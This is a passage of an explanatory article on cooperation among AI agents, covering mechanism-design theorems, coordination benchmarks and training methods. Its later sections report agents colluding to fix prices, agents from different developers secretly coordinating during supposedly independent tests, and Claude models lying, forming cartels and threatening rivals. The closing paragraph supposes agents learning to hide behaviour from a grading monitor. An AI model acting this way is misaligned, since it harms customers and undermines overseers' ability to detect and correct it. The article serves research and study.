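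The ranking reversed in a fifth game, the stag hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agents only have to settle on it. Full cooperation is worth 5 points, and agents averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediators, 4.79 with repetition and about 4.9 with reputation. Contracts helped least, although a designer going by the first four games would have chosen them. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models to reason about.

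The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. It starts with equal shares of all six models and adjusts the shares 1,000 times. Without a mechanism, models that sometimes cooperate get exploited and disappear, so the average falls. Under the last three mechanisms, models that defect or fail to delegate earn less than models that cooperate with one another, so they lose their share of the population and cooperation becomes almost universal.

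No model learns anything in this simulation. The result shows that the models that survive cooperate well together, which is encouraging for markets where users can replace a bad agent. It says less about a platform that has to accept whichever agents arrive, for which the earlier averages are a better guide. (The simulation leaves out reputation, because agents there do not play in fixed match-ups.)

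An average can also hide an unequal split. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would get if everyone defected, although this figure has a very wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Qwen did much worse after selection changed the mix of models.

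### Why the mechanisms differed in practice

The theorem shows that good strategies exist, but the agents still have to find them and trust the others to do the same. Contracts make this easiest. One good proposal is enough for the whole group, and once everyone has signed, cooperating can be the action with the highest payoff. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

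Mediators worked less well mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate consistently. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best move but still chose at random, with the stated aim of staying unpredictable. The problem with repetition was often that GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which gave their partners a reason to defect too.

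Agents used reputation to punish defection but not to reward cooperation. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had just defected, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Giving them the records of past partners, which the proof relies on, lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23, possibly because the models handle long histories badly.

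In the prisoner's dilemma, when agents saw only their partner's own record, raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.32, although in theory expecting more rounds should make cooperation easier.

Repetition can fail to sustain cooperation for another reason when all the agents are copies of one model. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anthropic, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which cut everyone's rewards.

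### No voting rule always rewards honesty

Agents with different goals may also have to agree on a single option, such as a design they will all use. Suppose three agents vote on designs A, B and C. The design with the most votes wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. The first agent votes for A and the second for B. The third prefers C, then B, then A. If it votes honestly, all three designs tie and A, its last choice, wins. If it votes for B, its second choice, B wins.

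Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, introduce a theorem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It applies to every voting rule that picks one winner from three or more options without using chance, when voters may rank the options in any order. Under any such rule, the favourite of one particular voter always wins, or some option can never win, or a voter can sometimes do better by voting dishonestly.

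Replacing the vote with another procedure doesn't help. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that if the players' choices determine the outcome without chance, only trivial procedures guarantee that every player, whatever it wants, has a strategy that is best regardless of what the others do.

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the analysis to lotteries. The only schemes that never give a voter a reason to lie are random mixtures of rules that let just one voter affect the outcome and rules that leave just two options possible. For example, a platform could pick an agent at random and adopt its favourite design. No agent would have a reason to lie, but the other agents' preferences would have no effect on the choice.

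Picking the middle request is a better solution when the options lie on a line and each agent likes an option less the further it is from the agent's ideal. Suppose three agents want spending limits of $30, $50 and $90, and the platform picks $50. The agent that wants $90 gains nothing by asking for $200, because $50 is still in the middle. If it asks for less than $50, it can only pull the limit further from what it wants. The same is true in reverse for the agent that wants $30. But a designer can't make preferences fit this pattern. Conitzer and Walsh note that rejecting votes that don't fit only forces voters to misreport.

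The theorem doesn't establish how often voters benefit from voting dishonestly or how much harm this does. In a simple majority vote between two options, voters gain nothing by voting dishonestly. Some voting rules are NP-hard to manipulate, but this is a worst-case result, and a capable agent may still be able to manipulate them in ordinary cases. Conitzer and Walsh warn that less informed voters may lose influence, which suggests that users with weaker agents could too.

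### Why some good deals fail

Payments can avoid the voting theorem because they let a designer assume that agents prefer more money to less. But bargaining has its own impossibility result. Suppose one agent holds a slot on a computer and another wants to buy it. Each knows what the slot is worth to its own user, but thinks its value to the other's user is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

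Ideally, the slot would change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that no bargaining procedure can achieve this in equilibrium if both sides must expect not to lose by taking part and no outsider pays a subsidy. The seller has reason to exaggerate its value, and the buyer to understate its own. A procedure can pay both sides enough to make honesty worthwhile, but those payments add up to more than the trade is worth. In this example, the subsidy has to average about $17 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from ideal trading.

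In one simple procedure, the buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. If the slot is worth $50 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks for about $58 and the buyer offers about $48, so they make no deal, although any price between $50 and $60 would have suited both. In this equilibrium, they trade only when the slot is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure does better on average in this setting without a subsidy.

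The missed deals are the least valuable ones, so the procedure still captures 84 percent of the possible gains in this example. A fixed price of $50, which each side accepts or rejects, would capture 75 percent and give neither side a reason to act strategically. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that private information eliminates at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

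The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that their ranges overlap, and that every value within each range is possible. The last assumption matters because if the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile deal. The theorem also assumes that agents care only about their average gain in money. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that fully efficient trade is possible if, for example, the two sides dislike risk enough. Earlier research reviewed in the same paper found that trade becomes nearly efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so the problem mostly disappears in large markets.

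Agents working for different users often won't know all the payoffs, and then even enforceable contracts can't guarantee that they make every deal worth making. This is consistent with the result about contracts in *CoopEval*, where everyone knows all the payoffs.

### A price for every effect on the group

Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, proposes a general way to align agents' incentives with a group goal. A planner writes a formula for the system's loss, which measures how far the group is from its goal. It then gives each agent a price that reflects how a small change in the agent's action would change that loss:

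price for an agent = −(change in the system's loss per unit of change in the agent's action)

The agent subtracts its own marginal cost, meaning the cost of doing one more unit, and does more if the result is positive or less if it is negative. For example, suppose two agents should produce 10 units between them. Agent 1 has a private cost, and agent 2 produces for free:

system's loss = (x₁ + x₂ − 10)²

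agent 1's cost = x₁²

Suppose agent 1 makes 4 units and agent 2 makes 2, leaving them 4 short of the 10-unit target. The price is twice the shortage, or 8. Agent 1's marginal cost is twice its output, which is also 8, so it has no reason to change its output. Agent 2 has no costs, so it makes more. That reduces the shortage and the price, so agent 1 cuts back. Eventually agent 2 makes all 10 units, which is the best result for the group, and the planner never has to know agent 1's cost.

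This works because each agent's total payment is the negative of the whole system's loss, plus an amount the agent can't influence. Whatever is best for the agent, given what the others do, is therefore also best for the group. Grassi proves that the best group result is the only equilibrium. Agents that adjust in small enough steps will reach it, provided that searching for better actions doesn't reduce their payoff.

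That is a universal guarantee in the sense used here, but it covers a narrow class of configurations:

- The planner knows the exact formula for the system's loss.
- Actions are quantities that can vary smoothly.
- The total loss, including the agents' costs, is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point and no other dips where agents could get stuck.
- Each agent's cost depends only on its own action.
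- Agents want to maximise their payment minus their costs. While adjusting, they react to current prices and don't try to manipulate later ones.

In a test where the loss had several local minima, the agents stopped at a loss 62 percent above the lowest possible, although this was still 45 percent better than when each agent considered only its own interest. Many failures in agent teams don't fit the assumptions at all because they involve discrete choices, such as whether to run a command or which of two file formats to use. Dividing electricity generation among power stations fits much better.

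The planner also has to cover the difference if payments to and from the agents don't balance. Giving up a balanced budget is a standard way around results like Myerson and Satterthwaite's. Grassi does not study whether agents would choose to take part. A planner that knows an upper limit on their costs could pay them enough to join, but would need an even larger budget.

Grassi's tests are numerical simulations, so they don't show how language models would respond to such prices. The last assumption on the list may be hard to meet, because an agent may not act on a price even when the planner has calculated it correctly. OpenAI's o3, for example, often failed to act on its instructions to maximise the group's revenue.

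### When sellers cooperate

The theorem in *CoopEval* covers only the players' own payoffs. If the players are competing sellers, they all prefer a high price, which their customers have to pay. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support this kind of collusion.

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product. Each bought it at a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, and competition pushes prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, one of them wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and they soon agreed on minimum prices.

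Without the channel, the agents still matched one another's prices through the public listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't prove it, because fierce competition would also lead to equal prices, close to 10. Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 the matched prices were, which is needed to tell collusion from competition.

Sellers can nevertheless collude without talking, for the same reason that repetition supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *n* sellers charge the same high price and share the profit equally. One that undercuts the others slightly gets almost the whole profit once, and then a price war leaves nothing for anyone. Keeping the price high pays if

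(1/*n*) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The threshold probability of another round for sustaining collusion is 2/3 with three sellers and 7/8 with eight. More sellers make collusion harder, but agents that can change their prices many times a day can be almost certain of another round.

Even then, collusion is not inevitable. In the similar test by Huang and colleagues, sellers with plain instructions colluded in only one of five runs, although they could exchange messages. But a platform can't rely on closing private channels to prevent collusion, because the public listings that let customers compare prices also let sellers notice and punish anyone who undercuts them. A third party that enforces contracts or mediates could refuse to support price-fixing, but sellers that meet repeatedly can fix prices without one.

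## Training agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners

Contracts, team leads and platform checks all need someone who can set them up for every agent involved. Agents that were good at coordinating could do without that person, and their skill might carry over to any partner and any task. This skill could come with greater general capability, or developers could train for it. A demanding form of it is zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to succeed with a partner it has never practised with.

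### The lever game

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use a simple game to explain the difficulty. Two strangers who cannot talk beforehand each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they both choose the same lever. The levers have no labels, so the players can tell them apart only by their point values.

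A player who wants the full point has to pick one of nine identical levers at random. If both players do that, they match one time in nine:

1/9 × 1 ≈ 0.11 points on average

If both choose the odd lever, they always match and get 0.9. That lever pays slightly less than the others, but it is the only one that two strangers can both single out.

The odd lever is a good choice even if the partner may not have worked this out. Suppose the partner chooses it with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Choosing the odd lever then earns 0.9*q* on average, and choosing any other lever earns (1 − *q*)/9. The odd lever does better when *q* is above about 0.11.

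Yet self-play, the usual training method, never leads to it. In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, and the copies can settle on any lever that pays 1. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, self-play agents scored 1 with their training partners but failed completely with agents from other training runs. A rule that breaks the symmetry, such as "take the lowest number", would help only if the levers had numbers and both players knew the rule.

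### Other-play and cross-play

Other-play is a small change to self-play. The partner still follows the agent's own strategy, but the software shuffles everything interchangeable in the partner's view of the game, differently in each round of training. The agent looks for the strategy with the highest value of

average score of (own strategy, shuffled copy of the partner's strategy), over all shuffles that leave the game unchanged

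When the nine levers that pay 1 are shuffled, an agent that always pulls lever 3 may find its partner pulling any of the nine, so it scores 0.11 on average. An agent that pulls the one lever that pays 0.9 always matches its partner, because the shuffle only swaps levers with equal payoffs. Hu and colleagues argue that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal and defines the problem more strictly, in terms of games without labels.

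To find out whether training has produced private conventions, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues did this with Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to exchange hints. The card colours are interchangeable, so those are what other-play shuffles. The highest possible score is 25:

| Training | With its training partner | With separately trained partners |
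|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and a prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good if agents are judged only by games with their training partners. Learning to predict whether a card is playable helped more on its own than other-play did, so shuffling is not the only way to discourage private codes.

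The partners in this table all learned by the same method, so they are not completely unfamiliar to each other. A harder test paired agents with twenty members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents whose training differed only in its random starting point, so an agent can do well in cross-play and still do much worse with people.

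Other-play also needs a list of which parts of a task are interchangeable. This list is easy to write for a card game with five interchangeable colours, but nobody has one for a shared codebase or a clinic's calendar.

### Varied partners and varied kitchens

A designer who cannot list the symmetries can instead train an agent with a population of partners that differ in habits and skill, as many researchers do. The standard test is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen to make and deliver soup. Agents trained this way can coordinate with new partners in the kitchen where they trained.

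Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained an agent only with copies of itself but varied the simulated kitchen, which a program drew from more than 10^17 possibilities. With new partners, this agent did better than agents trained in a single kitchen, even when the test kitchen was one that those agents had trained in and this agent had never seen. In 100 other kitchens that none of the agents had seen, agents trained with two leading single-kitchen methods scored zero.

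Training in many different kitchens probably helps agents work with new partners because they can't rely on habits that suit only one kitchen, such as "go to the third square from the left", and have to learn habits that work everywhere, such as keeping out of the other cook's way. In games with 80 people, these agents had the fewest collisions and the best ratings as partners, although agents trained with a rival method in those same kitchens scored more points. When Jha and colleagues gave copies of their agent extra training in one kitchen, the copies improved there but got worse in new ones.

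Training in varied environments does not always prepare agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Agents that trained in varied environments but only with copies of themselves still formed conventions about where to meet. With new partners and new goal positions, they scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied partners and varied environments.

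Zhang and colleagues first trained a set of partners across many environments and saved a copy of each at an early, middle and late stage of training. They then trained the final agent with all of these copies. The agent also had to predict what would happen next in the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. Its scores fell without this task. In Overcooked, the agent scored higher with 73 human players than any of the five other agents tested.

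In both studies, though, a "new environment" meant only a new layout, while the rules, possible actions and rewards stayed the same. The agents learned to make soup with strangers in unfamiliar kitchens, which is a much narrower ability than joining any team on any task.

Agents can also fail with unfamiliar partners because they have learned to let their training partner do the work. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) used a version of Overcooked with a small penalty for moving. In all 30 runs of ordinary training, one agent in the pair worked and the other hardly moved. The idle agent does well with a partner that works, but when it is paired with another idle agent, little gets done.

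Their remedy adds an opponent to the training, which takes over the partner's role and tries to make the agent fail, but pays a penalty for behaving unlike the real partner:

agent's score = lowest value, over all substitute partners, of (score with the substitute + distance from the real partner ÷ τ)

The parameter τ limits how far the substitute can depart from the real partner's behavior. When τ is close to zero, the substitute has to behave like the real partner. As τ grows, the substitute can do less work, for example, so an agent that relies on its partner for everything scores poorly. With a large enough τ, the free-riding disappeared and the agents did better with strangers. Warehouse robots trained this way in groups of four also delivered more in groups of ten than robots with ordinary training, which kept colliding.

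### Strangers that share a language

Unlike these game-playing agents, language models can read a description of the task and may draw on the same common knowledge as their partners. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether these advantages are enough for the models to coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also quit for a point or less. If the light had an agreed meaning, they would score 10 every time. Without an agreed meaning, a guess based on the light is right half the time and scores zero on average, while removing the wall guarantees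 10 − 5 = 5.

Pairs of different leading models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither code was inherently preferable and then used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the natural meaning was "dog".

Greater capability did not reliably help. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever animal it saw. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but it made some smaller models do worse. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

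Telling models that they were playing with an identical copy didn't help either. The share of games in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from about 75 percent to about 5 percent. It otherwise switched on the light, which gives Bob no information. Copies of a model may make the same choice in the same situation, but Alice and Bob have different roles, and the model had no consistent code linking the two roles.

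Words can even create new coordination failures. In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid 1.01 points and another had a big red arrow on it. Strategies written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while those by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either lever would be a sensible choice if both players picked it.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a shared written principle to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. In the cat-and-dog game, the agents now consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the principle reduced failures in six with Grok 4.1 Fast and in five with GPT-5.2. But in games that gave the players time to develop a convention, agents following the principle kept choosing the safe option. An automated search found a one-sentence version that worked better with Grok 4.1 Fast and brought modest gains for other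 models.

This is one of the better candidates for a transferable remedy because it is short and independent developers could adopt it without sharing code. They would still have to agree on it in advance, and it has been tested mostly in small artificial games.

Coordination can also break down after a good start. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, note that agents often keep following an old plan long after a new partner has visibly changed course. Their method uses a running estimate of what the partner is doing and interrupts the agent's plan only when the partner's actions contradict that estimate.

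### A low score at every difficulty

A much larger test, released in June 2026, is ALEM, which Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, built as a survival game. A team explores, trades, crafts tools and fights monsters. Some jobs require several agents to act in the same step, and in others one agent has to finish what another has begun within a short time. Harder settings demand more agents at once and leave less time. The scores are percentages of the total reward available:

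| Team | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 language models | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 18.6 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Agents trained on ALEM for a billion steps | 21.4 | 19.9 | 15.3 |
| Three of the researchers, one session each | 26.6 | – | 22.1 |

The average score hardly changed with difficulty because most of the models rarely got far enough for the setting to matter. Larger models did not consistently score higher. On the hard setting, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters scored 6.2 percent, lower than three models that each had fewer than 30 billion. Within the Gemma and Llama families, however, the larger models did better.

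The 6 percent figure reflects performance on ordinary tasks as well as coordination. On the hard setting, the models earned 5.6 percent of the rewards for ordinary tasks and 6.9 percent of those for coordination, so on average they were no weaker at coordination. The human players also scored far below 100, although they had time for only 455 of the 10,000 possible steps on the hard setting. None of the 13 models is among the strongest available now.

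GPT-5.4's results are better evidence that coordination is a separate skill. On the hard setting, it earned 11.8 percent of the ordinary rewards but only 4.2 percent of the coordination rewards. One of the smaller Gemma models earned 5.9 percent of the ordinary rewards but 9.5 percent of the coordination rewards.

Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 percent. In the clinic tests by Paliskara and colleagues, not having messages mostly did no harm, but agents there could leave notes for one another and did not have to act in the same step.

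Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams that mixed different models. All six gained less from coordination than the same models did in single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five of the six did better on ordinary tasks. The sample is small, but it suggests that tests with copies of one model overstate how well agents will work with unfamiliar partners.

### Paying for useful messages

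If greater capability alone doesn't reliably produce coordination, developers can train language models to coordinate. Rewarding a team for its final answer gives little guidance, because the reward doesn't show which messages helped. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) solve this problem with a practice task in which a program can calculate the value of each message.

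The team has to find the best of four options from a table of ratings, and each agent sees only some of the ratings. The program works out how likely the right option is, given what each agent knows, and adds up

team surprisal = −Σ log₂(probability of the right option, given what that agent knows)

An agent earns a reward when its message lowers this sum. Suppose one agent shares a rating that raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates. Each teammate's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits. Repeating a fact everybody knows earns nothing, and inventing a fact brings a penalty. Agents also earn rewards for asking questions, based on how much a truthful answer would lower the sum, and for using what they have learned.

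After this training, three small models improved on all seven collaboration tests that were not used in it. Qwen3-8B gained a total of 31.9 points across the seven tests, compared with 11.1 when the same training rewarded only the final result. The improvement therefore transferred from one artificial task to quite different ones, including maths problems and questions about documents. However, these results do not show transfer to unfamiliar partners, because the training used copies of one model.

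Many failures remained. Agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8 percent of the conversations classified with the MAST taxonomy, down from 26.3 percent, and withheld information in about 18.5 percent, roughly the same as before.

### Is trust a single dial?

Training agents to listen to one another could make them easier to deceive. Anthropic examined both sides of this in a pair of experiments.

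In one test, one of the four scouts sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable, yet Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent.

The other was the group decision that depended on private facts, which Mythos 5 groups got right about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models got it right only 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the facts that all four agents shared pointed to the wrong option. A group can do better only if an agent with a decisive private fact mentions it and the others give it enough weight.

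Anthropic argues that no general level of trust can fix both problems, because a more sceptical agent catches more lies but also dismisses more lone colleagues who are right. A small calculation supports this. Suppose half of all lone dissenting reports are true, and an agent accepts any such report with probability *t*:

share judged correctly = ½*t* + ½(1 − *t*) = ½

The result is the same for every value of *t*. But an agent that can distinguish true reports from false ones, accepting 80 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones, judges 80 percent of reports correctly. So raising or lowering trust in all reports equally doesn't help, but training that improves the agent's judgement could.

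The evidence suggests that agents can improve on both sides at once. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, which would be hard to explain if models differed only in how trusting they were. The training by Chen and colleagues offers a more direct test, because it rewarded agents for using what teammates told them. One of their tests required private facts, and another measured accuracy under pressure from peers. These are the scores before and after training, as percentages:

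| Model | Private facts needed | Peer pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 → 75.0 | 49.8 → 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6 → 71.9 | 46.2 → 47.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.9 → 40.0 | 45.1 → 45.7 |

The gains under peer pressure are small, and Gemma's could be due to chance, but training that adjusted only a single tendency would have produced losses. Qu and colleagues found something similar when pairs of small language models debated maths problems. Compared with ordinary training, training against a disruptive partner increased the share of debates that began with one right and one wrong answer and ended with both agents right. It also reduced the share that ended with both wrong.

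None of this shows that training can make an agent a good judge of liars. An agent can check a maths solution itself, but the agent with the scouts could not see the roads. It could at most notice that one scout contradicted others who had seen the same thing. A private fact is different because the other agents lack it but have no evidence against it. An agent that looked for contradictions between facts, and paid less attention to how many colleagues favoured a conclusion, could in principle do well in both of Anthropic's experiments.

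### When the instructions conflict

Good judgement about information may not help if the agents' tasks are incompatible. In the experiment where three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, 98 percent of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic ran each model 120 times for up to four hours and counted a truce only if all three agents accepted it. In the other runs, the conflict ended by force, ended when all but one agent gave up, or did not end.

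In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They left written explanations, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. That is probably the best available outcome, since even skilled agents cannot make one program end up in three languages.

The 98 percent figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, and the agents agreed to a truce only later. The three agents were also copies of the same model. A truce needs everyone's consent, so a Mythos 5 agent facing two agents that keep escalating might not get one.

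Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge" from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents. Its own results only partly support the claim about intelligence. Mythos 5 did very well in all three of these experiments, and Anthropic reports that accuracy in the private-facts test rose with the models' intelligence. But Anthropic also found that its most capable models were not consistently better at making peace and sometimes used force sooner. The cat-and-dog game and GPT-5.4's results in ALEM also show that a stronger model can coordinate worse. Capability seems to help in many settings, but not reliably enough for a designer to depend on it. It is impossible to tell from these comparisons how much of Mythos 5's success comes from capability and how much from its particular training.

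### What else cooperative training may teach

An agent that readily cooperates with other agents may also do so when its developers don't want it to. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) discusses cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated with one another during tests that were meant to be independent. One of the models involved was Mythos 5, the same model that nearly always reached a truce.

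According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that one cause was training agents to work under an orchestrator, which made them more inclined to defer to other agents. An agent with this habit may drop its own task for one that a group of agents has taken up. The evidence is still limited. Anthropic has not said whether it trains its models in the same way, and agents already looking for a way around the rules may have been the most likely to join in.

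Other kinds of training have different side effects. An agent rewarded for how much it seems to have contributed has a reason to exaggerate its share or hide its work from the others. Competitive training may encourage agents to exploit one another. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business after Anthropic had trained them to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared, which is fairly strong evidence that it was a side effect of the training. This matters for the problem of trust because practice against hostile agents is an obvious way to teach an agent to spot a liar.

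A developer could have another model watch for unwanted behaviour during training and penalise it, but Anderson doubts that this would be enough. As long as the behaviour helps agents earn a high reward, training also favours agents that hide it better, and they might learn to collude against the model that grades them.
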